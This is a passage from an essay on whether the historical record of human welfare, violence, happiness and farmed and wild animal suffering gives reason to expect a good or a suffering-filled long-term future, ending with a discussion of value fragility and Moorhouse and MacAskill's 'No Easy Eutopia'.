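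Foragers also faced serious hardship. Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan (2007) compiled data on hunter-gatherers studied in modern times and found life expectancies at birth of 21 to 37 years. Adults often lived to about 70, but around 40% of children died before they were 15, about the same share as among farmers.

Farming spread even though it made people shorter and sicker, because it produces far more food from each hectare and so supports more people. For most of history, populations grew with the food supply until everyone was close to subsistence again. A village of early farmers could drive off a band of foragers even though each farmer was worse fed. Once the population had grown, people could not go back to foraging, because the land would no longer feed everyone that way. Bostrom's objection distinguishes what a civilisation commands from what each of its members commands, and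 farming seems to have increased the first while reducing the second, even though the farmers sought happiness as keenly as anyone.

### Violence

Violence is the most disputed measure. *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (Pinker, 2011) makes the best-known case that it has declined. Pinker collected studies of prehistoric graves and of societies without states, in which roughly 15% of people on average had died violently. He estimated that wars, genocides and man-made famines killed about 3% of people worldwide in the twentieth century. Homicide rates in western Europe fell ten- to fiftyfold from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century. Governments gave up torture as a routine punishment, and the great powers haven't fought each other directly since the Korean War.

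The prehistoric evidence comes from a small number of sites. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that Pinker's list was full of sites with unusually many violent deaths, which was partly why archaeologists had written about them. Karnofsky reviewed the dispute and concluded that early societies were violent by today's standards, but that violent death rates probably rose before they fell.

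#### Whether the long peace is luck

The objections to the modern part are statistical. War deaths have a *heavy-tailed* distribution, which means that a few enormous wars account for most of them. The Second World War killed more people than all later wars combined. The average over several quiet decades is therefore a poor guide to the long-run average, which depends mostly on rare disasters that may not have happened yet.

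In *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts*, Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb (2016) studied more than 500 conflicts from the last two thousand years. They estimated that the true average severity was at least three times the average of the recorded wars, and that wars killing over ten million people come more than a century apart on average. If such wars start at random, on average once a century, the chance of 80 years without one is about 45%, so the absence of one since 1945 needs no special explanation.

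In *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, Aaron Clauset (2018) reached a similar result from a narrower data set. He took the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and built a model in which the risk of war never changes. This model often produced periods as peaceful as the one after 1945. By his calculation, the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before we could confidently call it a trend.

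Both papers show that there have been too few great wars to tell whether the risk of one has changed or stayed the same. The objections don't apply to the fall in homicide, because murders are common enough that a real change in their rate shows up quickly. So it's reasonable to believe that a European's risk of being murdered has fallen greatly since 1400 and to have no firm view on whether the risk of another world war has fallen since 1945. Karnofsky similarly concluded that everyday violence has declined, but when he included large atrocities, he found it unclear whether there was a robust trend over the last few centuries.

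Organised violence killed around 244,600 people in 2025, according to *UCDP* (2026), from the Uppsala University conflict data programme whose definitions most researchers use. That made 2025 the second deadliest year since the Rwandan genocide of 1994. There were 65 conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946. Rustad (2026), in *Conflict trends*, uses data from the same programme and gives a slightly higher total of over 255,000 deaths. Much of the increase from 2024 came from Sudan, where massacres in the city of El Fasher helped push deaths from deliberate attacks on civilians from 14,200 to 76,500.

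In a population of 8.2 billion, the 244,600 deaths in 2025 come to about 3 per 100,000 people. That was terrible by the standard of recent decades, but the rate during the Second World War was roughly a hundred times higher. If Clauset is right, both comparisons are of limited use for forecasting. The heavy tail matters most to someone worried about s-risks, because a century's average can look excellent until one event dominates it.

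### Income and satisfaction

Long life, enough food and physical safety are things that people want, but having them isn't the same as being happy. The economist Richard Easterlin raised this problem in *Does Economic Growth Improve the Human Lot?* (1974). At any one time, richer Americans said they were happier than poorer ones. Yet Americans on average were no happier in 1970 than in 1946, although their incomes had risen a lot. This became known as the *Easterlin paradox*. His explanation was that people judge their incomes by comparing them with other people's, so that when everyone gets richer together nobody gains on anyone else. (People also get used to what they have.)

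Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers (2008) replied in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* that Easterlin had data on too few countries to see the pattern. With many more, they found that people in richer countries are clearly more satisfied. Satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds about the same amount. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 a year makes about as much difference as going from $50,000 to $100,000. They also found that satisfaction had risen with growth in much of Europe, and that an apparent lack of progress in Japan came partly from changes in the survey questions. They accepted that Americans hadn't become happier.

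Easterlin and colleagues (2010) answered that growth and satisfaction are linked over a few years, as economies go into recession and recover, but not over ten years or more. In China, for example, income per person roughly quadrupled between 1990 and 2010, but surveys found that people were no more satisfied at the end than at the beginning.

The newest data partly support both sides. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), in the *World Happiness Report* for 2026, compares how people rated their lives in 2023–2025 with how they rated them in 2006–2010. Ratings rose significantly in 79 of 136 countries and fell significantly in 41. Most of the largest gains were in Central and Eastern Europe, where people had been catching up with the West, which fits Stevenson and Wolfers. But among Western industrial countries, ratings fell significantly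 in 15 and rose significantly in only four, although most of these countries had become richer, which fits Easterlin. Most of the countries with the largest falls were in or near major wars.

The dispute matters less for suffering than it may seem to, because both sides are mainly arguing about whether growth raises average satisfaction, including that of people who were already comfortable. If satisfaction follows the logarithm of income, growth should help most where people are poorest, and these people are the most likely to suffer from a lack of money. A country could end hunger while its average satisfaction stayed flat because its middle class had become slightly less content.

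### Judging a life and feeling it

Satisfaction is also a judgement rather than a feeling, which is why Sotala and Gloor were cautious about research on people in slums. *Making the Best of a Bad Situation* (Biswas-Diener and Diener, 2001) is one such study, of 83 slum dwellers, sex workers and people sleeping on the pavement in Kolkata, India, all of them very poor. They rated their satisfaction with their lives at an average of 1.93 on a scale from 1 to 3, where 2 was neutral. The slum dwellers' average was above neutral and that of the people on the pavement was well below it. Average ratings for particular parts of life, such as family, friends and food, were positive.

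The study can't show that poverty causes little suffering, even if the poor are happier than you'd think. A woman may be satisfied with her life because her children are well and her neighbours are kind, and still spend most days hungry and with an untreated toothache. It is just as wrong to assume that everyone below a poverty line is miserable, since the people in the study plainly valued much in their lives.

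The same gap shows up across the world. The polling company Gallup asks people to imagine a ladder with the best possible life at the top, step 10, and the worst possible at the bottom, step 0. It classes people as "suffering" if they put both their present life and the life they expect in five years on step 4 or below. In the typical country, the share in this group fell from 12% in 2014 to 7% in 2024, as Gallup reports. But Gallup also asks people whether they felt certain things during a lot of the previous day. Gallup's *State of the World’s Emotional Health 2026* (2026) gives these results, from which I have worked out the 2006 column by subtraction:

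| Felt during a lot of the day before | 2006 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Worry | 30% | 38% |
| Stress | 29% | 36% |
| Physical pain | 23% | 33% |
| Sadness | 18% | 26% |
| Anger | 19% | 23% |

A smaller share of people now judge their lives to be terrible, but a larger share are in pain. The number of people in pain would have grown even faster than the share, because the population grew too. There were about 4.7 billion people aged 15 or over in 2006 and about 6.1 billion in 2025, so the number in pain on a given day would have risen from about 1.1 billion to about 2 billion.

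We should not read too much into this. Populations have aged, and older people have more pain. People may also have become more willing to admit to sadness or worry. Helliwell and colleagues use the same polls and also find that negative emotions have become more common in every region, but they report that anger has become less frequent, while Gallup reports a four-point rise, perhaps because they compare different years. The world was already rich and healthy by historical standards in 2006, so these results don't show whether people felt better or worse in 1800, when surgeons operated without anaesthetics.

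Good feelings have remained common. According to Gallup's *Emotional Wellbeing* (2026), 70% of adults in 2025 had enjoyed themselves during a lot of the previous day and 72% had smiled or laughed a lot. Helliwell and colleagues calculate that positive emotions are about twice as common as negative ones. That supports the expectation of a positive balance, at least among humans and when measured by frequency. But none of these questions measures how bad the pain was. A stiff back and terminal bone cancer both count as one "yes", so the surveys are least informative about extreme suffering, the main concern of people who worry about s-risks.

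### What caused the improvement

Even if human life has improved since 1800 in most of the ways that matter, the argument works only if it improved because people pursued happiness and avoided suffering. If the improvement was a by-product of something else, such as competition for profit or military strength, it could stop or reverse once that no longer required healthy and comfortable people.

The wish to avoid suffering can't by itself explain the improvement, because that wish hasn't changed. A mother in 1300 wanted her child to live as much as a mother does now. The explanation must be that people gained the means to act on wishes they already had. If so, suffering should have fallen soon after those who suffer, or those who care about them, gained new knowledge, money or influence, and the kinds of suffering they could now reduce should have fallen most. If the improvement was instead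 a by-product of growth, it should have followed growth, regardless of who held the power.

Life expectancy doesn't follow growth very closely. In *The Changing Relation between Mortality and Level of Economic Development*, the demographer Samuel Preston (1975) found that countries in the 1960s had much longer life expectancies than countries with the same income in the 1930s. He attributed only 10–25% of the gain in life expectancy over those three decades to rising income, and the rest to other factors, including vaccines, insecticides and public health programmes. People developed these mostly to stop others from falling ill. UN IGME similarly credits the fall in child deaths since 1990 to decades of investment in immunisation, newborn care and nutrition.

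Economic growth by itself has sometimes made life worse. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney (1998) estimated that life expectancy in Britain's large industrial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to about 29 in the 1830s, as workers crowded into places without sewers or clean water. The cities were getting richer during this time. Big improvements came only in the last decades of the century, after many working men had gained the vote and councils had begun to spend heavily on sanitation.

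Grant Miller's *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (2008) comes closest to isolating the cause. American states gave women the vote at different times, so Miller could compare what happened in each state before and after. Local spending on public health rose soon after women could vote, and child mortality fell by 8–15%. The fall was confined to deaths from infectious diseases that better hygiene could prevent, as we'd expect if the spending was responsible. Women had surely cared about their children's health before then, but they had been unable to vote.

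Poverty is harder to classify. Mahler credits growth with reducing it, and the factory owners who hired poor workers mostly wanted profits. But the workers took those jobs because they wanted better lives, so at least one side was pursuing happiness. That pursuit produced good results when workers were free to leave. The cotton boom also made many people rich, but the slaves who picked the cotton got nothing from it.

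On balance, the record suggests that human suffering leads to its own reduction, sometimes very quickly, once those who suffer or those who love them gain power. This raises the odds of a future in which powerful agents rarely suffer badly, but it does much less for powerless beings. Unequal access to pain relief illustrates what can happen to them. Morphine is cheap, off patent and over two hundred years old. Yet *Alleviating the Access Abyss in Palliative Care and Pain Relief* (2017), the report of a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet*, estimated that about 61 million people a year experience serious suffering from illness that palliative care could ease, over 80% of them in low- and middle-income countries. Low-income countries received a tenth of a tonne of the nearly 300 tonnes of morphine and similar drugs distributed worldwide each year. The commission estimated that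 about $145 million a year would close the worldwide gap in morphine if poor countries could buy it at the prices rich ones pay.

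## Does the record still show improvement when animals are counted?

Farmed animals can't vote, quit or campaign, so the process that seems to have reduced human suffering doesn't work for them. Their numbers grew enormously during the decades when human lives were improving fastest, and most of them now live in crowded sheds, cages and tanks. Whether things have improved overall depends on how much weight each species deserves and on what life is like for wild animals, which vastly outnumber humans and farmed animals.

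### The counts

People slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses United Nations data. That was 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. The number was roughly 8 billion in 1961, when the data begin, so it has risen about elevenfold while the human population has risen less than threefold.

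Small animals account for most of the growth. Chickens make up the great majority of the total, and farmers now kill more ducks (4.2 billion) than pigs, sheep and cows combined. One cow supplies as much meat as well over a hundred chickens, so a family that switches from beef to chicken to help the climate greatly increases the number of animals it eats. According to Our World in Data's *More than 80 billion land animals are slaughtered for meat every year*, these figures also leave out the male chicks that egg producers kill because they will never lay eggs.

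Fish are harder to count because the industry records their weight rather than their number. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) divided the tonnage of farmed fish by the typical weight of a fish at slaughter. It estimated that farms killed 124 billion fish in 2019, nine times as many as in 1990. Fishcount's newer estimate for 2022, in *numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year*, is 130 billion, with a range of 86 to 180 billion. Fishing boats catch far more, an average of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion fish a year according to *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024). More than a quarter of these are anchoveta, a small fish that processors mostly grind into animal feed.

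Farmed invertebrates may already outnumber farmed fish. Daniela Waldhorn and Elisa Autric (2023) estimated that farms hold about 230 billion shrimp at any moment. Abraham Rowe (2020) estimated that farms raise at least a trillion insects a year, mainly for feed. The European Union allowed insect meal in fish feed in 2017 and in pig and poultry feed in 2021. The insect industry has struggled since, and Ÿnsect, one of its best-funded companies, went into liquidation in 2025. But if farmers fed chickens and fish even modestly more insects, they could add trillions of animals to the count.

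The number of animals killed in a year can be larger than the number alive at one time. A chicken raised for meat often lives only about six weeks, so a farm can kill several flocks a year. Anthis and Anthis (2019), in *Global farmed & factory farmed animals estimates*, estimated that 31 billion land animals and between 39 and 216 billion fish were alive on farms at any given time. The amount of suffering in daily life depends on how many animals are alive, while the number killed matters for the suffering caused by slaughter.

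They also estimated that factory farms hold 74% of farmed land animals and virtually all farmed fish. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) combines these estimates into a worldwide figure of 94%, compared with 99% in the United States. The worldwide figure is rough because it relies partly on a source that did not explain its methods clearly. The American definition of a factory farm depends on how many animals a farm confines and for how long, but not on how much space each animal has. These percentages don't measure how the animals feel, which requires evidence from the animals themselves.

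### Life in the main systems

Breeding causes many of the worst problems for chickens raised for meat. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised a breed from 1957 and a breed from 2005 on the same feed, and at eight weeks the modern birds weighed more than four times as much. Their legs often can't support that weight properly. Toby Knowles and colleagues (2008) watched 51,000 British chickens walk shortly before slaughter and found that over a quarter walked poorly and about 3% could hardly walk at all.

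A bird might limp without being in pain, so T. C. Danbury and colleagues (2000) gave chickens a choice between ordinary feed and feed containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy birds, and the lamest ate the most. This is quite strong evidence that lameness hurts, because the birds were acting to relieve the pain.

A hen in a typical American cage has less floor space than a sheet of printer paper, and can't spread her wings or build a nest. Cynthia Schuck-Paim and Wladimir Alonso (2021) estimated that keeping a hen in an indoor aviary instead of a cage spares her at least 275 hours of what they call disabling pain. The estimate depends on their judgements of how much each injury and frustration hurts. Even the better systems leave serious problems. When Ida Thøfner and colleagues (2021) examined nearly 4,800 Danish hens, around 85% had broken breastbones,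 and the fractures were common in cage-free systems as well as in cages.

Many pregnant sows spend months in crates too narrow to turn around in. Farmed fish have even less protection. According to Compassion in World Farming's *New study shows huge increase in global farmed fish numbers* (2023), 70–72% of them have no legal protection, and under 1% have protection at slaughter designed for their species. Schuck-Paim and colleagues (2025) estimated that a trout left to suffocate in air suffers for about ten minutes.

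This evidence doesn't settle whether these animals' lives are bad on balance. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the average factory-farmed life is, though they acknowledge that farmed animals usually have enough food and water and that breeders have made them less prone to stress than their wild relatives. They cite *Compassion by the Pound*, a 2011 book that rates the lives of caged hens and pigs as negative, but those of beef cattle, dairy cows, free-range hens and chickens raised for meat as positive. The rating for chickens raised for meat is the most controversial, and the evidence on lameness counts against it. It also matters most, because these chickens are most of the land animals people eat.

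### Reforms

Campaigners have won improvements, especially for hens. The European Union banned the barest cages in 2012, although it still allows larger ones with perches and nest boxes. In the United States, the share of laying hens kept cage-free rose from under 10% in 2015 to more than 40% in 2025, after hundreds of food companies promised to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

Companies have kept most of these promises. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal groups that campaigns for them, reported in 2024 that companies had fulfilled 89% of the cage-free commitments already due. But that figure counts a small restaurant chain and a giant supermarket equally. Among the largest buyers, Kroger weakened its target and Walmart said it would miss its own. Companies have also been much slower to keep promises to buy slower-growing chickens, which would do more to reduce lameness.

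The American change took roughly 100 million hens out of cages. From 2023 to 2024, the number of land animals slaughtered worldwide rose by about 1.6 billion. So conditions can improve for many animals while the total number living in bad conditions keeps rising. Looking only at reforms or only at slaughter counts would miss part of this.

### How much a chicken counts

Adding animals to the human record requires comparing them with people. If every being counted equally, farmed animals would dominate the total. But a chicken may be able to feel less than a person, and a fish less than a chicken. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest weighting each being by how conscious it is, or by how likely it is to be conscious at all, using brain size or the number of neurons as a rough guide.

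A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken's has about 220 million. If weight is proportional to the number of neurons, about 390 chickens match one person, but if it is proportional to the square root of that number, only about 20 do. The square root shrinks the differences between species, so it gives small animals much more influence.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz tried both weightings in a model of a future where a civilisation like ours settles space. Weighting animals by their number of neurons gave a positive result, because the settlers spread happy humans. Weighting by the square root of that number gave a negative result, because the suffering of the wild animals they also spread outweighed the humans' happiness. The model includes guesses about how humans and insects fare, how many insects there will be per person and whether people will eventually improve wild animals'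 lives, and different guesses could flip the sign again.

A simpler calculation for the present shows how much the result depends on the weights. For simplicity, it assumes a welfare value of +1 for a human life and −1, before weighting, for the life of a chicken or farmed fish. It also assumes that a fish has 10 million neurons, about as many as a zebrafish. The last column of the table below uses estimates by Bob Fischer (2023) of the research group Rethink Priorities, who compared how far apart a species' best and worst experiences might be. His middle estimate was 0.33 of the human range for chickens and 0.089 for carp.

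| | Alive now | Assumed welfare | Weighted by neurons | Weighted by square root | Weighted by Fischer's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 8.2 billion | +1 | +8.2 | +8.2 | +8.2 |
| Chickens | 28 billion | −1 | −0.07 | −1.4 | −9.3 |
| Farmed fish | 125 billion | −1 | −0.01 | −1.3 | −11.1 |
| **Total (billions)** | | | **+8.1** | **+5.4** | **−12.2** |

With either neuron weighting, human happiness outweighs the farmed animals' suffering, though the square-root total would fall to zero if the average human life were only about a third as good as the table assumes. With Fischer's weights, the animals' suffering is more than twice the humans' happiness. In 1961 there were around 4 billion chickens and few fish farms, and the same method with Fischer's weights gives a small positive total for that year. So on those weights, the balance has gone from slightly good to very bad during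 the period when human progress looks most impressive.

Neither neuron counts nor Fischer's estimates are a secure basis for a verdict. Much of a large brain is for things like language and planning, which needn't make a broken leg hurt more, and people who have had half their brain removed don't seem to feel half as much. Fischer's range for chickens runs from 0.002, which is close to the neuron weighting, to 0.869, which makes a chicken count nearly as much as a person.

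The amount of suffering on farms depends less on these assumptions. If chickens and fish can suffer, and most of them suffer a good deal, then the total has risen steeply since 1961, whatever positive weight the animals get. The weights only determine whether gains for humans make up for that increase.

### Wild animals

Wild animals are the largest and least certain part of the count. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite estimates of about 10,000 wild vertebrates and between 100 million and 10 billion insects and spiders for each human. Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) estimated that soil alone contains around 10^19 arthropods, over a billion per person, most of them mites and springtails.

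Such numbers can dominate the total even when each animal counts for almost nothing. At the low figure of 100 million insects per person, if each insect has 100,000 neurons, somewhat fewer than a fruit fly, the insects together have about 116 times as many neurons as the person. If each animal is weighted by the square root of its neuron count, the insects together count for about 108,000 times as much as the person.

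This helps explain how the sign of Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model can change. They expect the number of wild animals per person to fall as civilisation grows. If it fell a thousandfold, the insects would count for about a tenth as much as the humans under the neuron weighting, but about a hundred times as much under the square root. If human lives are good and insect lives are about equally bad, the first total is positive and the second is strongly negative. (These are illustrative numbers, not the ones in their model.)

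Nobody knows whether insects feel anything or, if they do, whether their lives are bad. Many small animals die soon after birth, which suggests a lot of suffering, but Groff and Ng's correction to Ng's model leaves open whether suffering outweighs enjoyment. People may misjudge nature because they picture large, healthy mammals, and because they imagine how they would feel in the animal's place, for example by assuming that a polar bear suffers from cold that doesn't bother it.

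The historical trend is hard to judge even where its direction is clear. Brauner and Grosse-Holz say that humanity's main effect on wild animals so far has been to reduce their numbers by destroying their habitats. This has prevented an enormous amount of suffering if most wild lives are miserable, but it has been a great loss if most are good. Because it happened by accident, it is poor evidence about what people would do for wild animals on purpose.

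The possibility of spreading wildlife beyond Earth makes the uncertainty more important. If there were only a one-in-a-million chance that our descendants will fill a million planets with wild animals, the expected number of animals on those planets would still equal the number on Earth.

### What a past trend licenses

Even a clear trend would be a weak basis for predicting the far future. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that we have about 200 years of industrial history to forecast from, while the future could last perhaps 500 million years on Earth and far longer elsewhere. That is like judging an eighty-year life from about seventeen minutes of it. They add that people in the past would probably have got such a forecast wrong, since they might not have thought about animals or known there was a universe to settle.

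The trends of 1921 gave forecasters good reason for optimism, and none of them pointed to an industry that would kill more than 70 billion chickens a year. Slavery had ended in most of the world, women had recently won the vote in several countries, and many places had laws against cruelty to animals. Farmers mostly kept chickens outdoors in small flocks for their eggs. In 1923, a hatchery sent Cecile Steele, a farmer in Delaware, 500 chicks instead of the 50 she had ordered. She raised them indoors for meat and sold them at a profit, and by 1926 she had a building for 10,000.

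The forecaster would have been wrong to extend a trend among humans to all beings. People who project the record forward have to choose whose record to use. The human trend since 1800 is the best precedent if most future beings are citizens who can protect their own interests, but farmed animals are a closer one if most are minds that others own and use. Averaging the two would tell us little, because the answer depends on which kind of being the future mostly contains.

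Palladium's *New Optimism Ignores Our Potential for Catastrophe* (2020) objects to writers who infer from past progress that the world is on a good path. It argues that technology has improved actual outcomes while adding possible outcomes far worse than any before. A world with antibiotics and nuclear weapons may get healthier every year until there is a nuclear war. This is a good reason to distrust the trend, but the catastrophes the magazine has in mind, like the war that Persson and Savulescu fear, would mostly destroy civilisation rather than fill it with suffering.

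### Is moral concern widening?

Optimists can answer that the important trend is in values. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that reasoning leads people to extend concern from their family and tribe to all of humanity and then to animals. People who have to justify their conduct to others impartially find it hard to explain why only their own group's suffering should count. If he is right, factory farming may be a failure that people will correct, as they corrected slavery.

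Some recent changes fit this view. British law has recognised crabs, lobsters and octopuses as sentient since 2022. South Korea voted in 2024 to end the dog meat trade. The charity Humane World for Animals reports that the number of animals killed on fur farms fell from about 140 million in 2014 to around 20 million in 2023, helped by bans in many European countries. But fur and dog meat are easier to give up than chicken because few people buy them, and efforts to protect animals have so far succeeded most fully where most people had to change least.

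Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect moral concern to keep widening, and think factory farming will more likely than not decline or end for moral and economic reasons, including cheaper substitutes like cultivated meat. But they admit that while there are convincing examples of widening concern, there is little hard evidence of a general trend. The essayist Gwern Branwen has argued that moral concern has also narrowed, since people have largely stopped caring about the interests of gods, ancestors and sacred animals. An optimist could say that people stopped caring about gods and ancestors because they learned that these have no interests to protect, not because they became less compassionate. Sacred animals are a better counterexample, since animals do have interests.

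Vinding gives several historical warnings in *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes*. Germany in 1900 was a colonial power with widespread antisemitism, but Vinding suspects that few Germans would have believed what their country would do four decades later. One country's collapse doesn't refute a trend across the world, and Germany's neighbours and their allies ended the Nazi regime within twelve years. But the role of other countries in ending it also makes the example more worrying for the far future, because a similar world government would have no neighbours to stop it.

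Vinding's other examples concern how much good arguments can achieve. The Buddhist monk Shantideva urged compassion for all sentient beings around the year 700, and most people still don't practise it. Lewis Gompertz and J. Howard Moore argued for animal rights before factory farming existed. Moore predicted in 1906 that views like his would one day "represent Public Opinion and Law". Neither man seems to have foreseen that animal farming would become far larger and in many ways crueller. Vinding suggests that today's campaigners may likewise be too focused on existing abuses to prevent worse ones.

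These examples are good evidence that a persuasive case for compassion can fail for a very long time, but weaker evidence that it will always fail. Few people in Shantideva's time could read him, and almost nobody could have fed a large population well without animals. Reformers now have mass media, richer audiences and better substitutes for animal products.

In *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), Jacy Reese Anthis, who co-wrote the estimate of how many animals live on factory farms, lists historical progress as an argument that humanity's expansion into space would be good, and historical harms as an argument that it would be bad. He objects that most of the progress has benefited a narrow range of beings, and that past progress is compatible with future progress, stagnation or decline. Powerful AI or very long human lifespans might also lock in people's values before their concern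 extends to more beings.

Anthis scored each argument by intuition and combined the scores in several ways. About 30% of the totals were highly negative, 40% weakly negative and 30% weakly positive. These are proportions of results from different methods, not probabilities of good and bad futures, and he warns readers to treat them with great caution. He found it striking that the totals were almost never highly positive, since many people who want to prevent human extinction assume that the future will be very good.

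The optimists' best reply is that we should project the causes of past suffering, not just its amount. Brauner and Grosse-Holz attribute the mistreatment of animals mostly to indifference, and expect future people to have more knowledge and cheaper ways to help. British industrial cities became deadlier before they became healthier, and a forecaster in 1835 who assumed death rates would keep rising would have been wrong. Factory farming could be at a similar stage. But the residents of those cities eventually got the vote and could demand sewers, whereas chickens will still depend on what people want for them.

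## Is flourishing harder to reach than the absence of suffering?

A future with almost no suffering could still be disappointing. A planet of bare rock contains no suffering, and a patient under general anaesthetic feels none, but few people would say that either is flourishing. One objection to optimism about the future is that although people may want things to go well, they will probably fail to achieve a good future, because it requires much more than the absence of pain.

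The objection combines two claims. The first is that removing suffering only brings a world's value up to zero, and something good still has to be created. The second is that flourishing needs many conditions at once, such as freedom, love, knowledge and variety, so a single failure can spoil it. Someone could accept either claim without the other. For example, if pleasure were the only good, an empty world would be much worse than a happy one, but a happy world might be fairly simple to create.

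We can't infer from either claim how much suffering to expect. A future that "loses almost all its value" might be a terrible place to live, but it might also be a galaxy with nobody in it, or a pleasant society that could have been a billion times larger.

### Is freedom from suffering already happiness?

The Greek philosopher Epicurus taught that once all pain has gone, pleasure can vary but not increase. Buddhists traditionally hold that craving causes suffering and that suffering ends when craving does. Sotala and Gloor describe a similar modern view, in which we begin to crave pleasure when we aren't enjoying ourselves, and that craving is itself a kind of suffering. Pleasure seems good because it briefly stops us from noticing irritations such as tight shoes, thirst, boredom and worry. Someone absorbed in music or calm in meditation also feels none of these irritations, so on this view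 they lack nothing, even without intense pleasure.

If that is right, removing all of a person's suffering makes them as happy as anyone can be, and doesn't just bring them to a neutral state. The bare planet is no longer a loss either. On this view, extra happiness has value only if it helps somebody avoid suffering, so a universe full of contented monks would be no better than an empty one.

Many people would reject this view if they had to choose between eighty years of unbroken calm and eighty years of love, children and discoveries with the usual headaches and grief. A defender can reply that the calm life only looks boring from outside, since boredom is a form of suffering and the person living that life has none. This is a good answer for anyone who worries about being bored, but it is less convincing for a scientist who wants to know how the universe began and doesn't care whether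 finding out will feel pleasant.

The view also sets a strict standard for contentment, because even a mild itch or a passing wish for better times counts as suffering. A society could abolish torture, hunger and depression and still fall short of this standard because everyone felt slightly restless. The strict standard makes little difference to the forecast of s-risks, which concern severe suffering. Epicureans and their critics could expect the same amount of severe suffering and disagree only about how good the world would be without it.

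### The fragility of value

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case that one failure can ruin a future in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless whatever shapes it inherits human values in detail. He imagines minds that have nearly all our values but lack one:

- A mind without boredom finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time.
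- A mind that cares about feelings but not about what they refer to feels as if it has made discoveries, found love and helped friends, when it has done none of these things.
- A mind that places no value on conscious experience makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this is possible.)

He has also compared values to a phone number. If you dial nine of the ten digits correctly, you don't reach someone 90% similar to the person you wanted.

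Even a very intelligent mind wouldn't see repetition as a waste of time if it lacked boredom, because it would judge its activities by its own values. It doesn't need boredom to succeed, either. If it has a million hours and a thousand possible activities, it can try each for an hour, using 0.1% of its time, and spend the other 999,000 hours on the best. Humans want novelty for its own sake because of how we happened to evolve, and Yudkowsky thinks most possible minds would explore only as much as their other goals required.

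The conclusion requires value to be fragile as well as complex. If ten good things each contributed a tenth of a future's value, losing one would leave 90%. Value is fragile only if its parts depend on each other, as they would if joy and knowledge were each worth little without the other. Yudkowsky's examples make such dependence plausible for some parts, though he grants that not every loss would destroy a future's value.

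In comments that appear in *What is human morals and metamorals?*, the economist Robin Hanson asked Yudkowsky whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values at all. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks lucky only because we judge it by the values it gave us. Another reader agreed that relentlessly pursuing a slightly wrong goal would probably produce a dull universe, but pointed out that nobody could do so without first gaining an overwhelming advantage over everyone else. *On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile while somebody is trying to define them but fairly robust once fully spelled out. An AI that pursued all human values plus some irrelevant goal could still create a good world, so leaving out a value would be much more dangerous than adding a goal.

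Yudkowsky's ruined futures are not hellish. He calls them dull and pointless, and his usual example is a universe tiled with paperclips. The mind without boredom even has a superb experience, and a classical utilitarian might be delighted for it to repeat that experience forever.

#### The Anna Karenina principle

Sotala and Gloor make a similar point with the Anna Karenina principle. Tolstoy opens *Anna Karenina* by saying that happy families are all alike, while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. The principle is that some things succeed only if many factors all go right. The biologist Jared Diamond applied it to domestic animals. People domesticated only 14 of the 148 species of large wild mammals that might have seemed suitable. A species has to eat the right food, grow quickly, breed in captivity (cheetahs rarely do) and stay calm around people (zebras bite), among other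 things.

Sotala and Gloor add that evolution and competition may push a civilisation in more or less random directions, and that bad events affect people for longer than good ones. If a good civilisation needs many things to go right, random changes will usually damage it. They conclude that uncontrolled development could eventually produce massive suffering, though they say this isn't guaranteed.

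The principle supports only part of that conclusion. It implies that failures will be common and varied, but not that they will be painful. For example, when people failed to domesticate the zebra, it stayed wild. A random change to a civilisation might make its people miserable, make them bland or kill them, and we need other evidence to estimate how often each would happen.

### How far short could a good future fall?

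In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) try to make the claim more exact by scoring futures on a scale. Human extinction with no worthwhile successor scores 0, and a *best feasible future*, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. They call a future *mostly great* if it scores above 0.5 and a *eutopia* if it scores above 0.9.

The numbers represent preferences between gambles. A future is worth 0.1 if it is as good as a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. So a society that almost anyone alive today would love to join could have a value of 0.1, provided that the best feasible society is enormously better.

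Their main example is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people who are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature is thriving, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even with so little suffering, this future could miss most of the value that is possible. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what it could have achieved by settling every galaxy within reach.

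They list many other mistakes a rich and free society could make. It might fill space with blissful machines when friendship and achievement also matter, or with striving and achievement when only bliss matters. It might create vast numbers of identical people, ban the most valuable experiences because they seem unnatural, or use up its resources too early. Most of these mistakes would mean missing something good, and only a few involve suffering, such as tolerating too much of it out of respect for people's autonomy.

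They argue that such mistakes are plausible because most people since the invention of farming have lived amid a moral catastrophe, such as slavery or the subjugation of women, often without realising it was wrong. They add that many people today should, by their own values, think the world is in one now. A cosmopolitan can point to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases, an opponent of abortion to over 70 million abortions a year, and a socialist to extreme inequality.

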